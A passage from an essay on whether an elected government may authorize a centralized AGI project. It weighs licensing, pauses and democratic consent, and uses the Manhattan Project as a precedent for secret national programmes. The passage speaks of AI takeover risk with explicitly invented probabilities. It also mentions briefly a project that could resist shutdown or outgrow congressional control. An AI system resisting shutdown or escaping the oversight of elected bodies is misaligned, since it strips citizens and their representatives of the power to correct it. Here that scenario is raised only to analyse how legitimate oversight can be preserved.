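The failings of the present course are a reason to change it, but they don't give anyone the right to impose central control. If a stranger is occupying your house, that doesn't entitle his neighbour to move in, even if the neighbour would take better care of it. The defender's reply would be hard to resist if the present course and central control were the only options, because neither would be authorized and the president could fairly say that he had chosen the less dangerous one. But several other changes would require much less power than a monopoly.

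The least demanding option is for the leading companies to slow down by themselves. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to go ahead, since they lead the field and need nobody's permission. He suspected that their calls for government help were an attempt to form a cartel or capture the regulators. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, thinks the AI companies want the state to take on their legal liabilities, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). A simpler explanation, which doesn't rule out those motives, is that many AI executives and researchers think they can't safely slow the race alone, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. A company that holds back does risk losing its lead to a less careful one. But it may still limit its own work without anyone's permission, so this option raises no question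 of authority and should come first wherever it would work.

Regulation and licensing bind everyone, so they need authority, but they leave several developers in place. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause or shutdown. A narrower version, like the one members of Congress were negotiating, would let companies challenge a blocked release in court. Freedom Bunker reports that Sacks fears officials would use such approvals to suppress opinions they dislike, and that he predicts a "surveillance and censorship state". Licensing therefore also carries some risk of autocracy. Limiting tests to dangerous capabilities and allowing appeals to a court would reduce that risk, and the regulator would not itself control the most capable AI.

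Adding licensing to the worked example, again with invented figures, changes what the president has to show.

| | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of lasting autocracy | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competing developers | 10% | 2% | 0.11 |
| Licensed developers | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.0875 |
| Central control | 6% | 5% | 0.085 |

Central control is still the best option, but licensing achieves 90% of its advantage over the present course. The president would be asking people to accept twice the risk of autocracy under licensing to reduce expected loss by a further 0.0025. If licensing cut the chance of takeover only to 9%, its expected loss would be 0.1025 and the case for central control would be much stronger. The comparison therefore depends on how well regulation works, which nobody knows yet.

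A pause would go further and stop everyone from training more capable models for a time. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Under such a ban, development would need public support before it could resume, whereas under central control it would go ahead and people would have to object afterwards.

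But enforcing a pause also takes coercion. Someone has to inspect data centres, track specialized chips and punish developers who cheat. A long pause might need a lot of surveillance, which officials could abuse. But they would not have sole possession of AGI, so they would still need the cooperation of soldiers and other officials, and people would have a better chance of removing them.

Other countries pose a harder problem. If only American companies paused, developers elsewhere could catch up, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join an agreement. To make developers everywhere pause, an American government would have to persuade or force people who cannot vote in its elections.

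## Can an elected government accept the risk on its citizens' behalf?

If the farmer is American, she can vote in those elections, and the president can tell her that she consents by voting. She never agreed to most of the laws she obeys, but her representatives agreed to them for her, and she had as much say as any other voter in choosing those representatives. If that is enough to justify tax law, an elected government may already have the authorization that the legitimacy objection requires, at least from its own citizens.

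### How a vote is supposed to carry consent

Locke thought that a government needs people's consent before it taxes them, but he let the majority consent for everyone, either directly or through representatives. He could do this because he believed that everyone who joins a political society first agrees to go along with the majority. So a representative's vote carries a citizen's consent only if the citizen made that first agreement, and few people really did. Even staying in a country doesn't show consent, Hume argued, if you are a peasant who can't afford to leave.

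In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between seeing a representative as someone people have authorized in advance to act for them and as someone who must answer to them afterwards. Pitkin thought both views were incomplete because neither tells representatives what to do in office. But the second gives the farmer a better reason to accept losing a vote, since the winners will have to answer to her later.

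An AGI project could break that connection. If it became a dictatorship, the farmer would have helped choose people who never had to answer for what they did.

### Risks that governments already accept

Governments often accept a risk of death for people who object to it. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that let Cambridge fine adults $5 for refusing a smallpox vaccination. Henning Jacobson, the pastor who brought the case, said a childhood vaccination had made him ill, and the Court accepted that vaccines harm some people. In 1957 Congress capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay after a reactor accident, which left people living near reactors with part of the risk. Governments have also drafted men to fight in wars.

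If a government is allowed to send a conscript to his death, it is presumably also allowed to expose him to a small chance of dying in a laboratory accident. The seriousness of the harm therefore can't be the only reason why a government shouldn't be allowed to accept the risks of central control.

A risk to self-government is different because people might be unable to take their power back, which was Dahl's objection to guardianship. Germans who disliked nuclear power could keep arguing until the country closed its last reactors in 2023. Similarly, a person who gives a friend power of attorney can dismiss him if he sells her house at a bad price, but she loses that remedy if he uses the power to prevent his own dismissal.

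War is the hardest case for this distinction, since a country that loses a war may also lose its self-government. Britain fought on in 1940 despite the risk of a German invasion, and hardly anyone thinks its government lacked the right to do so. A defender of central control can say that the president is likewise accepting one danger to escape a worse one. But Britain risked being ruled by an enemy that already threatened it, whereas the president would risk rule by an organization he had set up himself.

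The standing army is a closer precedent. Many Americans of the 1780s feared that a permanent army would become a tool of tyranny. The Constitution lets Congress raise one anyway, but forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Americans thus accepted some risk to their self-government but kept a way to withdraw. The same rule would work on an AGI project at first, because the project would need money for chips and electricity. The rule would stop working if the project could earn its own money or resist being shut down.

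### Whether a democracy can authorize its own end

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* that a legislature cannot give its power to anyone else, because the people have chosen who will make their laws. They grant the legislature authority "to make laws, and not to make legislators".

Congress therefore could not make the head of an AGI project the country's lawmaker, but advocates of central control want it to give a project only some specific powers, as it routinely does with agencies. The Supreme Court requires only that such a law contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and it last struck down federal laws for lacking one in 1935. Locke's argument would apply if Congress could no longer overrule the project, whatever the law said about who was in charge.

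Locke's argument also restrains only the legislature. He thought the people themselves could set up a democracy, an oligarchy or a monarchy, but could not submit to a ruler with arbitrary power over their lives. He argued that nobody can give away more power than he has, and that nobody has arbitrary power even over his own life. He based this last claim on the belief that people belong to God, so anyone who doesn't share his religion needs another reason to accept it.

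John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should usually let people make their own choices, even foolish ones, because this respects their liberty. But he made an exception for a man who sells himself into slavery, writing that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." The man gives up all his later choices, so respect for his liberty is no reason to enforce the sale.

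The same goes for a people that votes to end its democracy. We respect votes because we think people should govern themselves, and that is a poor reason to respect a vote to give up self-government permanently. The case against such a vote is stronger than the case against the slave's contract, because the slave gives up only his own freedom, while a majority that ends democracy also gives up the freedom of the minority and of everyone born later.

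The German Basic Law of 1949 turned a similar idea into a legal rule. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity and the principle that all state authority comes from the people. Parliament could not lawfully abolish democracy even by a unanimous vote. The drafters remembered the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even ones that departed from the constitution. Parliament passed it by 444 votes to 94, more than the required two-thirds. The vote was hardly free, since the government had arrested or shut out the Communist members and stormtroopers filled the building. The act was supposed to last four years, but by 1937 parliament was in no position to refuse a renewal.

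Germany's Constitutional Court used the clause in 2009, when it ruled on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty. It allowed the treaty but said the German parliament must keep powers of real political weight. Germany would face the same question of whether its parliament kept enough power if it wanted to join an international AGI project like the one MacAskill favours.

One objection to unamendable clauses is that they let one generation overrule all later ones. A clause that protects democracy is easier to defend than most, because later generations can still decide nearly everything else. They can also replace the Basic Law itself, which lapses under article 146 if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Like Locke, it therefore restricts representatives more than the people they represent.

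The US Constitution has no clause like this. Its only remaining permanent limit on amendments is that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. An American who argues that Congress may not risk democracy is therefore making a moral argument, which courts would not enforce in those terms.

### A small risk is not abolition

The defender can reply that none of this applies, because the president isn't proposing to abolish democracy. In the worked example, central control raises the chance of lasting autocracy from 2% to 5%, and elections would most likely go on as before. Similarly, a man who takes a job on a ship that pirates might attack risks being enslaved, but he has not sold himself into slavery.

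Mill treated risk and certainty differently. In his example, which is much like Enoch's, someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse, we may hold him back. If it is only dangerous, we should warn him and let him go, because "no one but the person himself" can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. This supports the defender's distinction, but it does not help the president much, because he would be judging the risk for millions of other people.

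The reply is still correct, though incomplete. If a democracy could accept no risk to itself, it could not have an army or a secret service. It also could not leave AI to competing companies, because that would risk a takeover.

But if a government exceeds its authority only when its decision is certain to abolish democracy, the reply would also allow a parliament to give one general sole command of the army, the police and the courts because he was probably honest. Elections might well continue, but most people would still say that parliament had no right to do it. They would object partly to the size of the risk and partly to parliament's inability to take the power back if it turned out to be wrong about him.

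Congress could keep that ability by authorizing an AGI project for two years at a time. If the 5% chance of autocracy were spread evenly over ten years, each two-year term would carry about one percentage point of it, and voters could replace members of Congress between renewals. But the risk would probably grow once the project's systems could do the work of soldiers and officials. If the first four terms carried half a point each, the fifth would carry three points. The fourth renewal, which would begin the fifth term, would then be the most important, and the project would also have the most influence over it.

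### Who inside the government may decide

If Congress has the right to accept the risk, the president in the worked example might still prefer not to ask it, even though his legislature is compliant. The best-known American case on whether he must ask is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War and with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He reported this to Congress, which did nothing. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three.

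Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither supported this one. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to settle strikes and decided against it. The president's role as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property to keep factories running at home.

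Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. A president who merged the AI companies without a new law would probably have uncertain authority. The companies would argue that the merger conflicted with what Congress wants, but Congress has not voted against merging them, whereas it had voted against seizing plants.

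The justices in the majority asked who had the power to order the seizure of the steel mills, so they didn't need to decide whether Truman was right that the war effort needed the steel. This is close to the distinction between having standing to decide and getting the calculation right. Some of the dissenters' arguments concerned the emergency, and whether an emergency changes who may decide is a separate question.

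A president would probably claim that Congress has already authorized him through the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Ackerman suggested using. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how this might work. The government can make companies accept defence contracts ahead of other work, and it can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for defence. By taking most of the advanced chips, it could prevent anyone outside its own project from training a leading model. The companies would remain private, but the effect would be close to nationalization. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a literal reading of the act seems to permit this, but that people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

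The text does give the president broad power. He may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market if it is scarce and essential to defence and the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Advanced chips might well qualify. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess presidents on national defence.

However, the act gives the government priority access to things it needs. A president who bought up chips to keep others from using them would be using it for a different purpose. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorization from Congress before claiming a power of great economic and political importance. Judges might require the same of a president who wanted to close an industry, though they disagree about how far the principle applies to presidents and to defence.

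The act's history also weakens Ackerman's suggestion that a president could use it to confiscate the AI companies. In 1952 the act still included a power to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers told the Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress let that power lapse the following year, so confiscating the companies would probably require a new law.

Even if a court upheld such an order, the farmer could fairly say that her representatives had never considered the question. The members of Congress who passed the act in 1950 were thinking about steel and aluminium. People who make a decision that might affect whether the country remains a democracy should know they are making it, and voters should still be able to hold them responsible.

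Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralize, but she thinks a centralized project would need a board with binding authority, and that Congress should create it by law. The board would approve or reject important decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more freedom to act. That would be a real check on the president. But she would fill the board with technical experts, and Dahl's point about nuclear weapons applies to them. Their expertise would qualify them to judge whether a model was safe, but not how much risk of dictatorship the country should accept.

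### What the president and the companies have agreed

By early December 2026, the US government had not authorized central control of AI. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

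The AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders leans away from central control. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law, appoints no government auditor and sets no common method of testing. Even with the president's signature, the companies can't accept a risk on the public's behalf.

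On 4 October Trump announced on social media a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to him and his chief of staff, and he said it would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as companies. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the vice president and the treasury secretary are also members.

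The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and that one of its vice chairs will build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

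Members of the Force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance. These promises are more definite than the accord's, but they are still voluntary.

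The public can't easily hold the government to account for some of its other work on AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump signed an order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs full access to the framework while it decides what to put into law. Representatives who are supposed to consent for the farmer need to know what they are consenting to.

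### The Sanders and Casar bills

A public vote in Congress on AI development comes closer to meeting the objection, and two bills would require one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

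The definition of superintelligence changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would ban AGI, and perhaps some systems that already exist. The sponsors' announcement on the day they introduced the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Under that wording, a developer could build human-level AI with the new department's approval.

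Both versions also ban AI capable of disempowering humanity, "including by overthrowing" the US government. The bill therefore addresses autocracy risk as well as misalignment risk, because it would ban such a system no matter who controlled it. The ban applies to any "person or entity", but it may not cover a centralized project run by the federal government, because courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government. A Congress that wanted to rule out such a project would do well to name the government explicitly.

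The bill would create a regulator, not a monopoly, but it would still give the executive branch considerable power. A cabinet department normally answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss, so a president could press it to approve his allies' models and delay everyone else's. The independent agency that El-Sayed proposed would be harder to use in this way. A biased department could do serious damage, because people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

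When he announced the plan, Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world" must determine the future of AI (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Congress can claim to speak only for Americans. For them, though, it would be the right body to pass such a law, and voters could still undo a mistake, because the "permanent" ban would last only until Congress repealed it.

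### What the midterms authorize

According to Landes, both bills were still in committee after the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers. Common Dreams reported that Sanders then said "the new Democratic majority must" pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress couldn't wait until 2027.

The elections gave the new members the ordinary powers of Congress, so from January 2027 they can hold hearings, pass AI laws by the usual procedure and refuse to fund a central project. They can do so without showing that voters chose them because of AI, just as a member who campaigned on taxes can vote on a war. S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 will lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January, so members will have to reintroduce them.

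It is hard to claim that voters endorsed a particular AI policy. People choose between candidates who each hold many positions, so a party can win even when most voters disagree with it on every issue. Suppose five voters care equally about three issues, and each votes for the party they agree with on most of them. Three voters each agree with party A on two issues and with party B on the third, which is a different issue for each of them. The other two voters agree with B on everything. A wins by three votes to two, although three of the five voters prefer B's position on each issue.

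| | AI | Taxes | Health care | Votes for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | Party A | Party A | Party B | Party A |
| Voter 2 | Party A | Party B | Party A | Party A |
| Voter 3 | Party B | Party A | Party A | Party A |
| Voter 4 | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |
| Voter 5 | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party B |
| Majority | Party B | Party B | Party B | Party A |

In Ostrogorski's paradox, a party wins an election by three votes to two although three of the five voters prefer the other party on each issue. Real elections are rarely so extreme, but a party still can't infer the public's view of AI from the number of seats it won.

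Votes on single questions are easier to interpret. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, about 33 of which were restrictive and passed. But voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, and some may have had no opinion on superintelligence.

The results offer even less support for central control. Sanders, Casar and Ansari were asking for a pause, a regulator and a ban, not for one project with sole control of the technology. The elections also gave the president no new authority. He wasn't on the ballot, and he can still veto whatever Congress passes, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

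The new Congress could still pass a law creating a central project, and if the president signed it, no one could accuse him of acting alone. A one-vote majority in each chamber might be enough, if the Senate's rules allowed a simple majority to pass it. Amending the Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both chambers and then three-quarters of the states. A project that could end elections would be at least as great a change as an amendment, and later majorities may be unable to reverse it, so a narrow majority is a weak basis for creating one.

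## What does the Manhattan Project show about secret national programmes?

Congress funded the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build the atomic bomb, but few of its members knew what the money was for. The project began in 1942 and employed about 120,000 people by early 1945. Its records have long been open, so we can check who agreed to what.

### Hiding the money

President Roosevelt left broad policy to five people, whom the Department of Energy's history of the project calls the Top Policy Group. They were Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and two scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. At the end of 1942 Bush asked Roosevelt for money to move from research to building a bomb. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) quotes Bush's advice that defending the request before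 an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Bush wanted Congress to vote a sum that Roosevelt could spend at his discretion.

Bush also feared that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably right, but that makes the secrecy harder to excuse, because secrecy also kept Congress from refusing a gamble it might have thought foolish. Bush estimated the cost at $400 million, and it came to about $2 billion.

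Money for the Manhattan Project came from two ordinary parts of the War Department's budget, the Corps of Engineers and a fund called "Expediting Production". Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described the arrangement in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). He and Marshall had testified about the project only in closed sessions and off the record. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and Roosevelt told his officials to brief the leaders of Congress. The dates below come from Patterson and from the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

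| Date | Members of Congress | What they learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 February 1944 | House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin | The project's history and cost, and what the bomb could probably do |
| June 1944 | Senators Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges | Much the same |
| Early February 1945 | A House subcommittee on extra funding | That the project was secret, vital to the war and had cost $1.2 billion so far |
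| 24 February 1945 | Representatives Albert Engel, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth | A general outline |
| May 1945 | Engel, Taber and three other members of the House Appropriations Committee | What they saw on a two-day guided visit to the Tennessee plants |

By mid-1944, officials had briefed seven of the 531 members of Congress on the bomb. Congressional leaders hid the money in larger bills and told colleagues that it was for the war and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On This Day, FDR Approves Funding the Manhattan Project*.

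Engel wouldn't accept this. He told Patterson that his committee had a duty to find out what the War Department was doing with public money, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson replied that he didn't know what the project was himself. Either he was asking for money without being able to explain what it was for, or he was deceiving the people who had to approve it. Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel eventually agreed not to object on the House floor in return for a visit, and the visitors came back convinced that the army had spent the money well.

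The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) describes the project as the template for later secret programmes, which had hidden budgets and told Congress very little. Under current law, the secretary of defense can restrict notice of the most sensitive programmes to eight members of Congress, the chairman and senior opposition member of each of four committees. A secret AGI project might therefore be legal even if only about as many legislators knew of it as knew of the bomb in 1944.

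### What Truman knew

Harry Truman was a senator when the project began, and nobody briefed him. In June 1943 his committee on defence spending asked why the army was buying land near Pasco, Washington, where it was about to build a plutonium plant. Stimson asked him to leave the site alone, and he agreed. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* says he first learned of the project after Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Wellerstein thinks Truman had some idea of its goal earlier and even leaked it to a constituent. Both accounts could be roughly right if Truman had heard about a secret weapon without learning what kind it was.

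Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, brought a 23-page report, which is among the documents Wellerstein collects and annotates in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Stimson also gave Truman a three-page memorandum warning that the weapon might eventually destroy modern civilization. Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like reading papers, and the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes.

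The Department of Energy says that Truman then decided to use the bomb, on the advice of Stimson and a committee. Not Even Past, a history website, finds very little evidence that he made such a decision, and concludes only that he didn't stop a process already under way. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". The order issued that day named four cities. Most scholars don't think he misunderstood what the target was, but Wellerstein does. After the second bomb, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt because he couldn't bear the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people.

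If Wellerstein is right, the only person with clear authority to approve the bombing misunderstood what he was approving. A president who authorized an AGI project after a short briefing from the people running it could easily be in the same position.

### Britain's lost veto

Britain had a right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. British scientists had done much of the early work, but Britain couldn't afford a full programme while fighting for survival and reluctantly accepted American leadership. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled the two countries' efforts and promised not to use the bomb against anyone else "without each other's consent" (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*).

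Britain consented to the use of the bomb on 4 July 1945, at a meeting of a joint committee in Washington, without Parliament's knowledge. By then the Americans had built the bomb and chosen the targets, so refusing would have been very hard.

Congress didn't know about the agreement either. In 1946 it passed a law that stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any country, including Britain. Senator Brien McMahon, the law's sponsor, later told Churchill that the law would not have passed if Congress had seen the agreement. Several senators were appalled when they learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto, and in January 1948 Britain gave it up in return for a limited exchange of information. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

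So secrecy protected the agreement during the war but helped destroy it afterwards. Countries that joined an international AGI project, such as the one MacAskill favours, would want their vetoes written into a treaty that legislatures had ratified. They would also want to keep control of something the leading country needed, perhaps some of the chips.

### The scientists who objected

In June 1945 the physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory. In their report, dated 11 June, they argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make the world distrust the United States and start an arms race. They expected the Soviet Union to have its own bomb within a few years, so they thought only an international agreement to control the technology could give lasting protection. They asked the government to first demonstrate the bomb to representatives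 of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck took the report to Washington, was told that Stimson was away, and left it with Stimson's assistant, George Harrison. Four senior scientists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, considered a demonstration and replied on 16 June that they could think of none likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems the bomb raised. Dahl later made a similar point about guardians.

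Five days later the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*. Papers Past's *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 press report, says the committee assumed from the start that the United States would use the bomb and never really weighed the opposing scientists' views.

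Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade Roosevelt to begin the research, tried to reach Truman. In May 1945 the White House sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Szilard recalled Byrnes asking how Congress could be persuaded to fund more atomic research if it saw no results from the money already spent. Hiding the cost from Congress had thus created a reason to use the bomb.

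Szilard then organized a petition to the president. The final version, dated 17 July and signed by 70 people at the Chicago laboratory, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published the detailed terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused them. Even if Japan refused, it asked him to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves kept it until 1 August, when Truman was still in Europe. Truman almost certainly never saw it, and the army kept it secret for years.

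The petitioners didn't speak for all the scientists. On 12 July the laboratory's director polled 150 of them, and 23 wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective militarily. The most popular option, with 69 votes, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Nobody explained the term "military demonstration", and some may have thought it included an attack on a city.

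The petitioners' standing is also questionable, because the scientists represented the public no more than Groves did. But they were asking the president, who did have the standing to decide, to do so with the relevant facts in front of him. Hastings-Woodhouse, who studied how to make a centralized AGI project safer, proposes a dissent channel through which technical staff could raise safety concerns anonymously and the project would have to resolve them. This would have made it harder for Groves to hold back a petition, but it wouldn't have informed anyone outside the project.

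### The risks of the first test

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat. If the reaction produced energy faster than the hot air radiated it away, it would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, but Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to Michigan to tell Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory.

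Compton wrote in his memoirs that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, reported that he had resolved to stop the work if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe later said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that such destruction was impossible.

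The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Los Alamos report LA-602, dated a year after the first test. They calculated a safety factor rather than a probability. This was the energy lost to radiation divided by the energy the reactions produced, so a value below 1 would mean the fire could spread. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, yet the factor never fell below about 1.6, and it fell that low only at temperatures far beyond those of any bomb then under consideration. Even so, they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

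Buck's figure, if it was real, falls between the limits of 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 that Hansson found in proposals for acceptable risks of death. With about 2.4 billion people alive, it meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. In the worked example, central control still leaves a 6% chance of AI takeover, which is 20,000 times Buck's figure. A tiny estimate can also be badly wrong if the theory behind it is wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT, but the force was 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay almost inert.

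In 1942 Compton didn't yet know how small the risk of igniting the atmosphere was. He was deciding how much risk of extinction to accept to avoid Nazi rule, which is much the same choice the president faces between AI takeover and autocracy. He decided privately, for everyone on Earth, including people in neutral countries. The physicists were right that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, and a risk so close to zero arguably needs no one's permission. That is a good defence of the test itself, but it doesn't justify Compton's decision, which he made before the risk was known to be so small.

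People near the test site had no warning of fallout, a much more likely danger. The army exploded the first bomb at Trinity, in the New Mexico desert, on 16 July 1945. That day Harrison (1945) sent Stimson a telegram disguised as a report on a patient's operation, saying that a local press release was necessary because interest extended a "great distance". The commander of a nearby air base told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up and hurt nobody. The army had soldiers ready to evacuate ranchers but moved no one, and fallout drifted over inhabited land. A study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later reported radiation levels in public areas about 10,000 times higher than the government now allows. Congress first made New Mexicans who lived downwind eligible for compensation in 2025.

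The army could have moved those families for a week without telling them why. That would have aroused curiosity, but the explosion did anyway.

### How much had Americans authorized?

In December 1941 Congress declared war on Japan and pledged all the country's resources to winning. Countries build powerful weapons in secret during wartime, and Congress voted the money for this one. The seven congressional leaders who were told about the bomb promised their support, and most other members were content to trust them. On this evidence, the decision to build the bomb had some real authorization, but the members who didn't know what they were funding consented to very little.

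The Manhattan Project was secret and rushed mainly because of the fear of a German bomb. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, told the researcher Arjun Makhijani that until the spring of 1945 he expected Germany to be the target. An Allied intelligence mission had found in 1944 that the Germans were not close to building a bomb. The project carried on, and hardly anyone outside it knew enough to ask whether the original reason still held. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned because the project continued without a German threat.

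The public found out about the Manhattan Project on 6 August 1945. Most workers at the plutonium plant learned from a local newspaper that afternoon what they had been making, according to the Oregon History Project's *Richland Villager Headline, It's Atomic Bombs*. In a Gallup poll that month, 85% of Americans approved of the bombing. Truman's announcement had described Hiroshima as "an important Japanese Army base", so people were approving of an attack rather different from the one that had taken place.

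Congress could now hold a proper debate. The War Department wanted a bill that gave military officers a large role in controlling atomic energy, and scientists who could finally speak in public lobbied hard against it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put a civilian commission in charge and required it to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". Within a year of Hiroshima, the scientists had achieved far more by arguing in public than they had through the project's own channels.

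A defender of the project might say that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ratified it, meaning that the proper body approved it after others had acted without that approval. The act is reasonable evidence that Congress was glad to have the bomb. But it set rules for the future, and Congress couldn't consent on behalf of the dead in Hiroshima. It also made secrecy permanent by keeping nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided to release it. The act still has some weight as ratification because Congress could have chosen otherwise. Congress controlled the money, and the army handed over its plants when the law required it. If an AGI project were strong enough to ignore Congress, a vote to approve it would not be evidence of consent.

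### Scarry's argument

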